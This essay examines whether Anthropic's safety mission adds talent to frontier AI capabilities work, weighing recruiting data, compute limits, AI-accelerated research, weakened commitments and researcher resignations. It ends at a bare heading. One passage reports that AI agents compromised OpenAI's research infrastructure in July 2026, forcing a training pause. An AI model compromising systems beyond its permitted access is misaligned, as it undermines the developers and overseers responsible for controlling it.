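Two months earlier, Google had lost two famous researchers within a day of each other. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic, which suggests that a recruit's friends can matter as much as the employer's mission. Such moves could also explain some of Anthropic's lead over time, because each well-liked recruit makes the next one easier to hire.

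Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He said that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" and that he was eager to return to research. Fortune (2026) discussed his decision alongside Anthropic's run of successful models, rapidly growing revenue and valuation approaching $1 trillion. Anyone who wanted to do important research at a successful company had good reason to choose Anthropic that spring, even if it had no safety mission.

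Product success explains the earlier moves less well. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI was a far more successful business than Anthropic, yet its early recruits were leaving faster than Anthropic's. SignalFire noted that developers were growing fond of Claude, but that can hardly explain why people joined Anthropic before Claude was on sale. The mission and loyalty to colleagues are more likely explanations for those years.

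Access to computing power is a poor explanation for why people left DeepMind, since Google has as much of it as anyone. It may help explain why people left start-ups such as Thinking Machines for larger companies.

By 2026 the mission's effect on recruiting was almost impossible to separate from that of commercial success. Gergely reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 51 percent of coaching requests at Interviewing.io, an interview-preparation company. OpenAI's share was 16 percent, which leaves 35 percent for Anthropic, about twice Google's 17 percent. Gergely attributed this to momentum and perhaps a "halo effect" from Anthropic's seemingly principled stance. Amodei still credited the mission that year when he boasted that Anthropic kept staff better than OpenAI, according to Techmeme's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic has a higher retention than OpenAI*.

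People who deal with these researchers professionally mention other motives. An executive recruiter told Axios that the moves were partly about money and partly "some ego about changing the world". Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that even clients with a lot of equity often worried that their good fortune might not last. Some researchers fear that AI will soon automate much of their work, so they want to be paid while their skills are scarce. That gives them a reason to take the best offer now, and should make refusals rarer as AI improves.

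"Ego about changing the world" is also hard to tell apart from commitment to a mission. A researcher who joins Anthropic to be there when someone builds superintelligence would also be happy in an equivalent role at OpenAI, but she may describe her motives in the same words as a researcher who joins to make it safe.

Some engineers leave because of their employer's mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that in 2026 Meta started offering large equity grants to senior engineers who had resigned to join Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. One long-serving engineer had begun interviewing after Meta forced them onto a data-labelling team. When that engineer's colleagues leave for Anthropic, they make it look more attractive, though they might have left for almost any company.

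### Recruits who had already worked for a rival

The engineers who moved to Anthropic in SignalFire's 8-to-1 and 11-to-1 ratios came from OpenAI and DeepMind respectively, so they had been willing to work for a rival, usually until they left. Their moves are good evidence that they preferred Anthropic, for whatever reasons, but poor evidence that they would have refused to work anywhere else.

A few may have become refusers while working there, after losing faith in their employer's leaders. But in the data they look the same as colleagues who wanted better equity, and Meta was hiring from the same companies at the same time.

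Departures from Anthropic could be more revealing than arrivals, because they show where its former staff are willing to work. Pobar and Bakhtin reportedly went to Meta, so at least by then they were willing to work for another frontier developer. If most people who left Anthropic went to universities or nonprofits despite having offers from other frontier developers, that would be much better evidence for the argument than any number of arrivals from OpenAI.

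The recruits who matter most to the argument are those who came from a university or an unrelated job after turning down other developers. Ratios of moves between rival companies exclude them, and Zeki's count of Anthropic's arrivals doesn't separate them from people who came from Google or OpenAI.

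## Whether mission recruits add to capabilities work

A physicist who turned down OpenAI and Google DeepMind but joined Anthropic has enlarged the frontier workforce. She makes models more capable only if she works on capabilities herself or frees a colleague to do so. Even then, her net contribution is much less than her full output if Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good.

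### The case for taking a capabilities job

Anthropic's mission gives people who fear AI a reason to join a pretraining team. Safety researchers want frontier models to study, so somebody has to build them. A company with a leading product also has money and the attention of governments, which it can use to promote safer practices. In a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted mockingly, Anthropic calls this a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave frontier development to others. On this view, an engineer who makes training more efficient contributes to safety even if she does no safety research.

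In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a commenter illustrated this reasoning with numbers in a reply to Samin, a critic of Anthropic. An employee might think that AI would have a 15 percent chance of destroying humanity if Anthropic built artificial general intelligence, and a 30 percent chance if another company did. By her estimate, each percentage point that her work adds to Anthropic's chance of building it would cut the total risk by 0.15 percentage points. Samin objected that other companies could still build their own systems after Anthropic did. The commenter doubted that most of Anthropic's staff think this way, but believed that some of the most influential do.

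People who worry about AI disagree about how many of them should act on this case. In another online discussion, one participant said they often met people who believed Anthropic's leaders misled safety-minded staff but still thought capabilities work there was "among the best things you can do". These people typically believed that moderately more effort on ordinary safety measures would substantially reduce the danger, and they expected Anthropic to make that effort.

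The participant personally thought that capabilities work at Anthropic was probably somewhat good for the world, but that it was the best choice only for someone far better suited to it than to safety research or other useful work. Most altruistic people, in this view, should therefore do something else. If worried researchers follow this advice, few of them will take capabilities jobs, but those few should be unusually good at them.

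Another writer advised people who already do capabilities work, and won't be talked out of it, to do it at Anthropic or, failing that, at Google DeepMind. Anyone who follows this advice moves from one developer to another without adding to the number of people working on frontier capabilities.

### What mission recruits work on

Samin wrote that "dozens" of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, and that they would not do this work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. No other public statement comes as close to describing the recruits in the argument. But it is an outsider's estimate, and Samin did not explain how he arrived at it. If Anthropic had 1,000 people in capabilities work, "dozens" would mean between 2 and 10 percent of them.

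The people Samin describes need not be refusers. Someone might be willing to do safety research at Google DeepMind but to train more powerful models only at Anthropic. Without Anthropic, she would still work for a frontier developer, but not on capabilities, so a count of refusers would not include her.

Anthropic's founding also shows that people who care about safety often do capabilities work. In an online discussion of the split from OpenAI, one participant pointed out that none of the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment team at the time had gone to Anthropic. Others replied that many people had worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety but had other roles there, including engineering. Those who left for Anthropic included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Sam McCandlish, who had held a fellowship on the safety team before building the team that studied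 how models improve with size. They brought Anthropic the skills it needed to train large models, but they had already been using those skills on frontier models at OpenAI.

Careers advisers have also steered worried people towards a wide range of jobs. A critic complained that the 80,000 Hours job board, which described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, included general posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. One was for a product manager at Anthropic to "rapidly prototype different products and services". Another was for a software engineer at OpenAI to help build and deploy powerful AI systems. After the complaint, 80,000 Hours removed one listing because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had, but kept most of the others. A reader who trusted the board could have gone into product development believing it was a safety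 career.

### When safety work speeds up capabilities

A recruit who does only safety research can still speed up capabilities work. The standard example is RLHF, which makes a model both better behaved and more useful. Safety work now also affects how soon a developer can train its next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists catching unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training among the steps needed to improve a model, alongside designing experiments and fixing bugs. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

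On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while staff strengthened security and monitoring. If ten more safety and security engineers had helped finish this work in one week, training would have resumed a week earlier, even though none of them would have done capabilities work.

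A larger safety team might equally have found more problems and prolonged the pause. Whether a safety recruit frees colleagues for capabilities work depends on why the company wants the safety work done. If a model must pass certain tests before release, somebody has to run them, and hiring a safety researcher may allow an engineer to return to pretraining. If the company funds interpretability research only because good people have applied to do it, hiring another of them doesn't free anyone for capabilities work.

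### What 100 refusers would add

A recruit's additional talent is the capability that the whole frontier gains because she joined, after subtracting what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a safety-focused developer has hired 1,000 people for capabilities work, and 100 of them are refusers. If the frontier is short of suitable people, nobody else would have filled those 100 jobs, and the frontier gains 100 workers. But if money or computing power limits the number of jobs, and each job has plenty of qualified applicants, other people would have filled all 100. If each replacement would have produced 10 percent less than the refuser, the frontier gains the equivalent of about 10 workers.

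Because nobody knows the real share of refusers, the table repeats the calculation for a low share and a high one.

| Refusers among 1,000 hires | Gain if their jobs would have stayed empty | Gain if others would have filled them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 workers | 2 workers |
| 10% | 100 workers | 10 workers |
| 40% | 400 workers | 40 workers |

A small share of refusers can therefore add more workers than a larger one. Refusers add 20 workers at 2 percent if their jobs would have stayed empty, but only 10 workers at 10 percent if other people would have filled those jobs. Probably some jobs would have stayed empty and other people would have filled the rest. If half of the 100 jobs in the 10 percent case would have stayed empty, the gain is 50 workers from those jobs and 5 from the rest, or 55 in total.

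The 10 percent difference in quality is easy to misjudge, because the runner-up may still work at another frontier lab. Suppose Anthropic hires the refuser over a second choice who would have produced only 5 percent less. The second choice goes to OpenAI and takes a job from another candidate, who goes to Google DeepMind and displaces someone who ends up at a bank. If that last person would have produced 25 percent less than the refuser, the frontier gains a quarter of the refuser's output, five times the difference between Anthropic's two candidates.

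The gain is smaller if refusers would have advanced the frontier from elsewhere. For example, each of 100 refusers might have stayed at a university and published methods worth 5 percent of what she now adds to the frontier. If their current jobs would have stayed empty, the gain falls from 100 workers to 95. If others would have filled those jobs, it falls from 10 workers to 5.

### Whether people or computing power limit progress

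Opinion about what frontier developers lack has shifted with the supply of chips. In 2025, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argued in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* that computing power had become more abundant and that talent was the new bottleneck. The enormous pay offers that summer supported this view. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling computing power a "gating factor" that might become more important as other obstacles shrank.

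Researchers compete for chips because they have to test their ideas. AI developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and some methods show a benefit only at large scale. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and that chips are useless without researchers to think of experiments worth running.

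OpenAI's security restrictions in August 2026 created a small natural experiment. For a week, researchers could use its newest class of models much less, and the computing power allocated to that class fell by 59 percent. They quickly moved other work onto the free chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. This suggests that the researchers had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, as one would expect if computing power was the tighter limit. But the substitutes may have been experiments that nobody had previously thought worth running.

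*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate how easily AI developers can substitute researchers for computing power. Its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, substitution is easy, so a company short of chips can still make progress by hiring. The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and shows almost no substitution, so an extra researcher would add little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, and the result depends heavily on which model is right.

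Recruits can still be valuable under the bus model, because a company with idle buses badly needs drivers. Their value depends on whether buses or drivers are scarce at the time. That could explain why an extra researcher might have been worth a great deal in 2021, when far fewer people were working on large language models, and might be worth less now.

A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a middle position. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the pace of research progress is proportional to

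labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If researchers worked twice as fast with the same chips, research progress would be about 46 percent faster. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. He attributes only about two-thirds of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs.

The formula can roughly estimate how much 100 refusers would speed up progress. If the frontier had 5,000 capabilities workers without them, an invented figure, they would add 2 percent to its labour. Research progress would speed up by 1.1 percent and overall progress by about 0.7 percent, or nearly three days of progress a year. With Greenblatt's lower and higher exponents, the gain ranges from one and a half days to about three and a half. If other people would have filled the jobs and the refusers add only 10 workers'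 worth of labour, the gain is about six hours.

These estimates are probably too high for workers of average ability. Greenblatt's formula applies to existing staff working faster, which he points out is much more valuable than adding the same proportion of new people. New people have to coordinate with everyone else, and they can't do much to speed up work that must be done in sequence.

The number of jobs can grow over time. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes a developer's researchers more productive, the developer has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. The same should apply when a developer recruits more good people. Anthropic can afford many more chips with the $81.3 billion from its stock market listing, though it still has to wait for manufacturers to deliver them and for data centres to be ready.

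For ordinary engineering jobs, i​t seems more likely that others would have filled the posts.

Frontier developers attract far more applicants than they can hire, and many people who stay away would never have received an offer. In the discussion under Samin's post, a machine-learning specialist who had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier guessed that hundreds of technology workers in San Francisco might avoid AI companies for similar reasons, and that the companies might have wanted to hire only ten of them.

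### How rivals respond

Counting jobs at one developer leaves out the effects on others. When Anthropic hires an engineer from OpenAI, OpenAI looks for a replacement and may have to pay more to get one. These effects can spread quickly. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's rivals responded to its 2025 hiring campaign by recruiting from Meta and from each other, which pushed pay to unprecedented levels.

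Higher pay draws in people from trading firms, universities and other technology companies. A safety-focused developer can therefore enlarge the frontier workforce even if it hires no one who would have refused to work for other frontier developers. If it recruits 900 people from rivals and the rivals replace 300 of them with newcomers, the frontier workforce grows by 300. But any well-funded new competitor would have the same effect. The growth is due to the mission only to the extent that the company needed it to raise money or assemble its first team.

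Rising pay also reduces the gain from recruiting refusers when frontier developers are short of workers. If the 100 refusers had stayed away, developers would have offered everyone else more, and perhaps 30 outsiders would have joined for the higher pay. The refusers' net contribution would then be 70 workers instead of 100.

### A few exceptional recruits

A few exceptional people may matter more than the average recruit. Another commenter under Samin's post argued that small teams made many of the field's breakthroughs by pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time, citing Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's first GPT models. The commenter allowed that someone else might have had the idea a month later if Radford had dropped it, but doubted it would have happened that soon.

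Even a month would far exceed the three days a year that 100 average recruits might add. If one refuser in a hundred were such a researcher, that person could account for most of the group's contribution. But nobody can reliably identify these people in advance. The best-known candidates at Anthropic were also mostly working at the frontier before they joined. The early team had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, John Jumper had become well known at Google DeepMind, and Andrej Karpathy had become well known at OpenAI.

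### When AI does part of the research

AI agents do a growing share of the work that developers once needed recruits to do. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate may have risen partly because researchers chose more suitable tasks to delegate. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

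OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent, or four people on a team of ten, though the trade was hypothetical.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, assuming that Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more computing power for experiments.

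Doubling overall progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than double, because chips and training runs do not speed up with them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers may be working as if they had ten days in each ordinary day. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. A 2 percent larger workforce is a very small gain by comparison.

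But AI could make each recruit either more or less valuable. If agents multiply what every researcher can do, 100 refusers still add 2 percent to a workforce of 5,000, and that 2 percent produces more progress than before because everyone works faster. If agents work largely on their own and the chips that run them are already fully in use, a recruit adds only her own work and no extra agents. At OpenAI's October level of use, each researcher accounts for 6.7 workdays a day if an agent's workday is counted as equal to a person's, which overstates the agents' work. The 100 refusers would then add only 0.3 percent to the total.

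How much a recruit adds also depends on the kind of work they do. A project might take 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of judgement, meaning choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If agents cut the coding to 6 hours, the project takes 46 hours. A recruit who halves the coding time then saves 3 hours instead of 30. One who halves the judgement time still saves 20 hours, which is now 43 percent of the project instead of 20 percent.

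*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models roughly this mechanism mathematically. In the model, research consists of many tasks that all depend on one another, and as AI takes over more of them, the remaining human tasks limit research as a whole. The example also shows why a large increase in code produces a much smaller gain in research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions behind that estimate.

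In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, and people still set the company's research priorities and decided which results to pursue. A mission that attracts competent programmers is therefore worth less than it was, but one that attracts a few researchers with excellent judgement may for now be worth more. That advantage may not last. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's staff sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to humans, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge.

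### The missing numbers

Nobody has published what share of any developer's capabilities staff are refusers, or how many jobs would have stayed empty without them. The difference in quality between the people hired and those they displaced is also unknown, as is what refusers would have contributed elsewhere. Without these figures, the table's range of 2 to 400 workers can't be narrowed much, though the upper end requires both a very high share of refusers and a severe shortage of people.

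Developers could supply some of this data. Anthropic, for example, presumably knows how long its research posts stay open, how its interviewers rated the runners-up, and where many of those candidates went to work, based on their public profiles.

Outsiders also lack a good measure of how much people or chips limit progress inside a frontier developer. METR observed no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

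## Whether the effect counts for or against safety-focused developers

Anthropic's mission may have added people to capabilities work, though nobody can say how many. If it has, supporters would call that a success because it helps a careful company keep up with less careful ones, while critics would see harm in people who fear AI helping to build it faster.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

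Anthropic says it builds frontier models because safety researchers need to study them. In its 2023 statement of its views on safety, it admitted a trade-off. Safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. If Anthropic is right, its safety work needs excellent capabilities researchers, and a mission that attracts them is an asset.

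Lower pay could also help such a company compete with a richer rival. Suppose the careful company can spend $1 billion a year and its rival $1.2 billion, and each employs 400 researchers. If the rival pays its researchers $1 million each, it has $800 million left for chips. The careful company has the same amount left if its researchers accept $500,000. Anthropic may have saved money this way in its first two years, though there is no sign of this in its recent salaries. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, estimated that dozens of people do capabilities work only because the work is Anthropic's. He writes that Anthropic presented its talent to investors as a core strength and claimed to do what OpenAI does for a tenth of the cost. Low salaries could not explain a saving that large, because computing is a large expense. More of the saving might come from researchers wasting fewer experiments.

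Supporters also expect the competition for staff to improve rivals' behaviour. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic was trying to pull the industry in "a direction where everyone can be the good guy". In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. But the organisers of the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit had asked leading developers to set out such policies, and there is no public evidence that either company acted because it was losing recruits.

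Amodei claims that rivals copy Anthropic's practices after enough candidates mention them, but this would be much stronger evidence if a manager at one of those rivals confirmed it. In the best-documented response to a safety-focused competitor for staff, OpenAI reportedly offered large bonuses and extra equity to keep people who might have joined Safe Superintelligence. Such offers do nothing to make OpenAI's models safer.

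Committed staff may have more influence on their own employer. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. According to Samin, who relies on unnamed sources, Anthropic's leaders first told employees that state regulation was a bad idea, then softened their opposition after staff pushed back. The public record is consistent with a change of position but doesn't show the cause. Anthropic wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form, obtained most of the amendments it wanted, and then sent the governor a more favourable letter that did not formally endorse the bill. The governor vetoed it. Samin tells this story to discredit Anthropic, but if he is right about the staff, it also supports the case for safety-focused developers, because a company with fewer worried employees would have faced less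 pressure to change.

### The charge that a safety image sped up scaling

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme for AI safety researchers, thinks the safety community should not have supported Anthropic. He argues that a group of safety-minded researchers around Amodei greatly accelerated AI development, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and that their reputation for caution brought them money, engineers and goodwill. He acknowledges that he is arguing one side.

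Much of his evidence comes from a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. In her account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay release to give itself time to make the model safe. OpenAI instead began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed their managers for resources to build something similar.

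Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. One of them, Tom Brown, was also the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

How much they accelerated AI is far less certain. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Google's behaviour supports this guess, since it had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT is based, yet did not invest in language models on a comparable scale until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to scale up, for their own reasons, so OpenAI might have built GPT-3 without Amodei's group. The group's work at OpenAI also came before Anthropic had hired anyone, so it is evidence about what OpenAI gained from recruiting on a mission,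 but tells us little about Anthropic's recruits.

Ellen's case against Anthropic itself starts in March 2023, when the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. In April, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic could have built such a model without publishing its methods, so the plan did not strictly contradict the March statement. But an engineer who had joined to study models that others had already surpassed would have found herself at a company that planned to surpass everyone else's.

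Some people in the field think the earlier acceleration was good. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, has defended it by pointing to the risk of a hardware overhang. If chips had kept improving while everyone trained small models, the first developer to discover the value of scale could have made a sudden and enormous jump, leaving society little time to adapt. Christiano guessed that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety research a slower field would have had time to do. Ellen replies that manufacturers build more chips when developers buy more, so early scaling may have enlarged the supply available for later jumps.

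### Tallinn on what would have happened anyway

Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who has long funded AI safety work, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Ellen believes Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without them. But Tallinn says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. He thinks the founders chose sympathetic investors because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

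That answer is convincing about money but less so about people. A venture capitalist's $100 million buys the same chips as Tallinn's, but it may not attract the same staff. Tallinn considers it plausible, though unclear, that Anthropic recruited more easily early on because it could point to "aligned" investors. Suppose ten engineers joined in 2021 only because people they trusted had backed the company. If venture capitalists had provided the money instead, Anthropic would have had the same budget but might not have hired those ten, at a time when very few people could do the work.

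Another member of the safety community had declined to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans, and Tallinn says the same concern made him hesitate. But he does not think the world would obviously have been better if he had not invested. His general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so a full assessment of his investment's effects would have to include the safety research his gains fund.

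### Whether Anthropic kept the promises that attracted staff

Samin's main charge is that people joined Anthropic because of commitments that it later weakened. The best known of these is the supposed promise not to push the frontier of capabilities. Samin reports that Moskovitz and another early investor both left conversations with Amodei believing Anthropic had made this commitment, and that prospective employees heard it too. A writer who discussed this with Amodei in October 2022 remembers a policy of training models at the frontier for research but releasing only "second-best" ones.

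Anthropic's public documents contain no promise to stay behind the frontier. The closest is its 2023 explanation that it had held back the first Claude until the gap with publicly available models narrowed. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. Some employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority for a time but never a commitment. The company changed course, but whether it broke a promise depends on what was said in private conversations, which the participants remember differently.

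The written commitments are easier to check. The 2023 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to defining the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. Later versions contain neither commitment. Samin says that Anthropic removed the first without announcing it and acknowledged removing the second only in a later list of changes. When a journalist asked about the second, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed its promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) was still drawing attention to that removal in September. Samin is right on the central point that commitments made to the public and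 to recruits grew weaker.

Applicants also had less chance to hear from disillusioned former employees. Until mid-2024, some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred people from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. After critics exposed the practice, co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce them. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but one person who had signed said his had very explicitly barred him from doing so.

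An employee who joined in 2021 said many of the factual claims in Ellen's criticisms were wrong. The employee strongly disagreed with Ellen, and said they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years earlier. Before joining, the employee wrote down conditions for leaving, and later added others. The conditions included a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy and the abolition of Anthropic's trust without a good replacement. The employee had also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

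If many of Anthropic's staff have made similar resolutions, its leaders have a strong reason to behave well. But a company can avoid violating a policy by rewriting it through its own procedures. Another participant asked whether the 2026 revision counted as a violation and, if it did not, what would.

Samin asks people to do alignment research at Anthropic if they must, but not to advance its capabilities. In reply, a commenter was sure that Anthropic's leaders sincerely want humanity to survive, but unsure whether their capabilities work makes survival more likely. Much of the argument about broken promises concerns the leaders' sincerity, which matters for trust but does not settle whether the recruiting advantage is harmful. A sincere company that is wrong about its effect on the race could do more damage than a cynical one, because people who would otherwise refuse capabilities work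 would find it easier to believe.

### Whether Anthropic absorbs the people who would object

Some critics consider Anthropic worse than OpenAI for this reason. One wrote in an online discussion that Anthropic was the most effective company at getting people who fear extinction to accept the financial incentives, keep quiet and go along with capabilities progress. The critic thought OpenAI had been the most effective until Amodei's group left, but was uncertain by orders of magnitude about how much harm each company did.

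Another participant guessed that if an average frontier developer does 100 units of harm for each dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. That participant also saw a real, though less than even, chance that Anthropic was the worst of all, because its reputation could create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation.

The evidence supports part of this charge. Worried people do gather at Anthropic, which employed nearly half of the signatories of the July 2026 statement calling for a way to slow AI down. But those employees spoke out by signing a public request that governments help restrain their own industry. Critics would need to show that those employees would have said or done more if they had worked elsewhere.

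A supporter of working at the frontier argued the opposite. If everyone who worries about AI avoids capabilities work, that work will be left to the people who worry least. The supporter thought this would matter more than the slight delay from having fewer builders, and was amazed that so many people in the field assumed otherwise.

### Coxon's resignation

A safety mission that helps a developer attract people can also hurt the developer when those people leave in protest. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he moved to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach. The mission therefore drew him to capabilities work at Anthropic, but he had not been refusing such work, since he was already doing it at OpenAI. He quit the industry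 in September 2026, four months after the move.

Coxon criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He was rejecting the reasoning that makes Anthropic's mission attractive to worried engineers. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify continuing.

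Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both apparently shared much of Coxon's view of the danger, but neither resigned.

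The loss of one pretraining researcher is unlikely to have slowed Anthropic much. His resignation probably mattered more as a warning to future recruits. Axios reported that his post had more than 115 million views. Readers had good reason to think he meant it, because he had given up his unvested Anthropic shares. The people most likely to heed him are the cautious researchers whom Anthropic's mission is supposed to attract.

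### Bengio's call to leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argued that companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, and that no company or country was prepared to build AI safely. He rejected each American developer's claim that it must win the race because only it would use the technology morally. He said he was not judging people who stay, and conceded that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he had once told himself that others would fix the dangers in time, and now thought he had believed this so that he could keep doing work he loved.

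Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. People who would refuse every frontier developer except Anthropic may now have another place to go, which would weaken Anthropic's hold on them. Ellen's history is a reason for some caution here too. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted it. If LawZero ever needs frontier models and billions of dollars, it could come under the same pressures.

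The usual reply is that leaving only makes room for somebody less careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes this as a trap, in which everyone believes that stopping alone "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who think they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join METR, where he can examine developers from outside.

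His departure also shows a difficulty with Bengio's appeal. People who prioritise safety often do safety work, and if they are the ones who leave, a developer becomes less able to notice problems while its capabilities teams carry on as before.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally productive capabilities workers, 300 of whom are deeply worried about AI, and 200 of those 300 leave. If the developer replaces them with unworried people who are 90 percent as productive, it loses 2 percent of its output, and the worried share of its staff falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. If it can't replace them, it loses 20 percent of its output, and the worried share falls to 12.5 percent. Bengio's call makes most sense in the second case. In the first, the developer hardly slows down, and far fewer people remain inside to object when its leaders want to drop a commitment.

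Leaving together would avoid some of this, because no rival would gain from one company's losses. Coxon seemed to have more than individual resignations in mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion that researchers take "this moment to call for different conditions". A threat to leave can be more useful than leaving if employers believe it. Benton points to antitrust law as one obstacle for the companies, since developers that agreed to restrain themselves together could currently face liability.

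### The premises on which they differ

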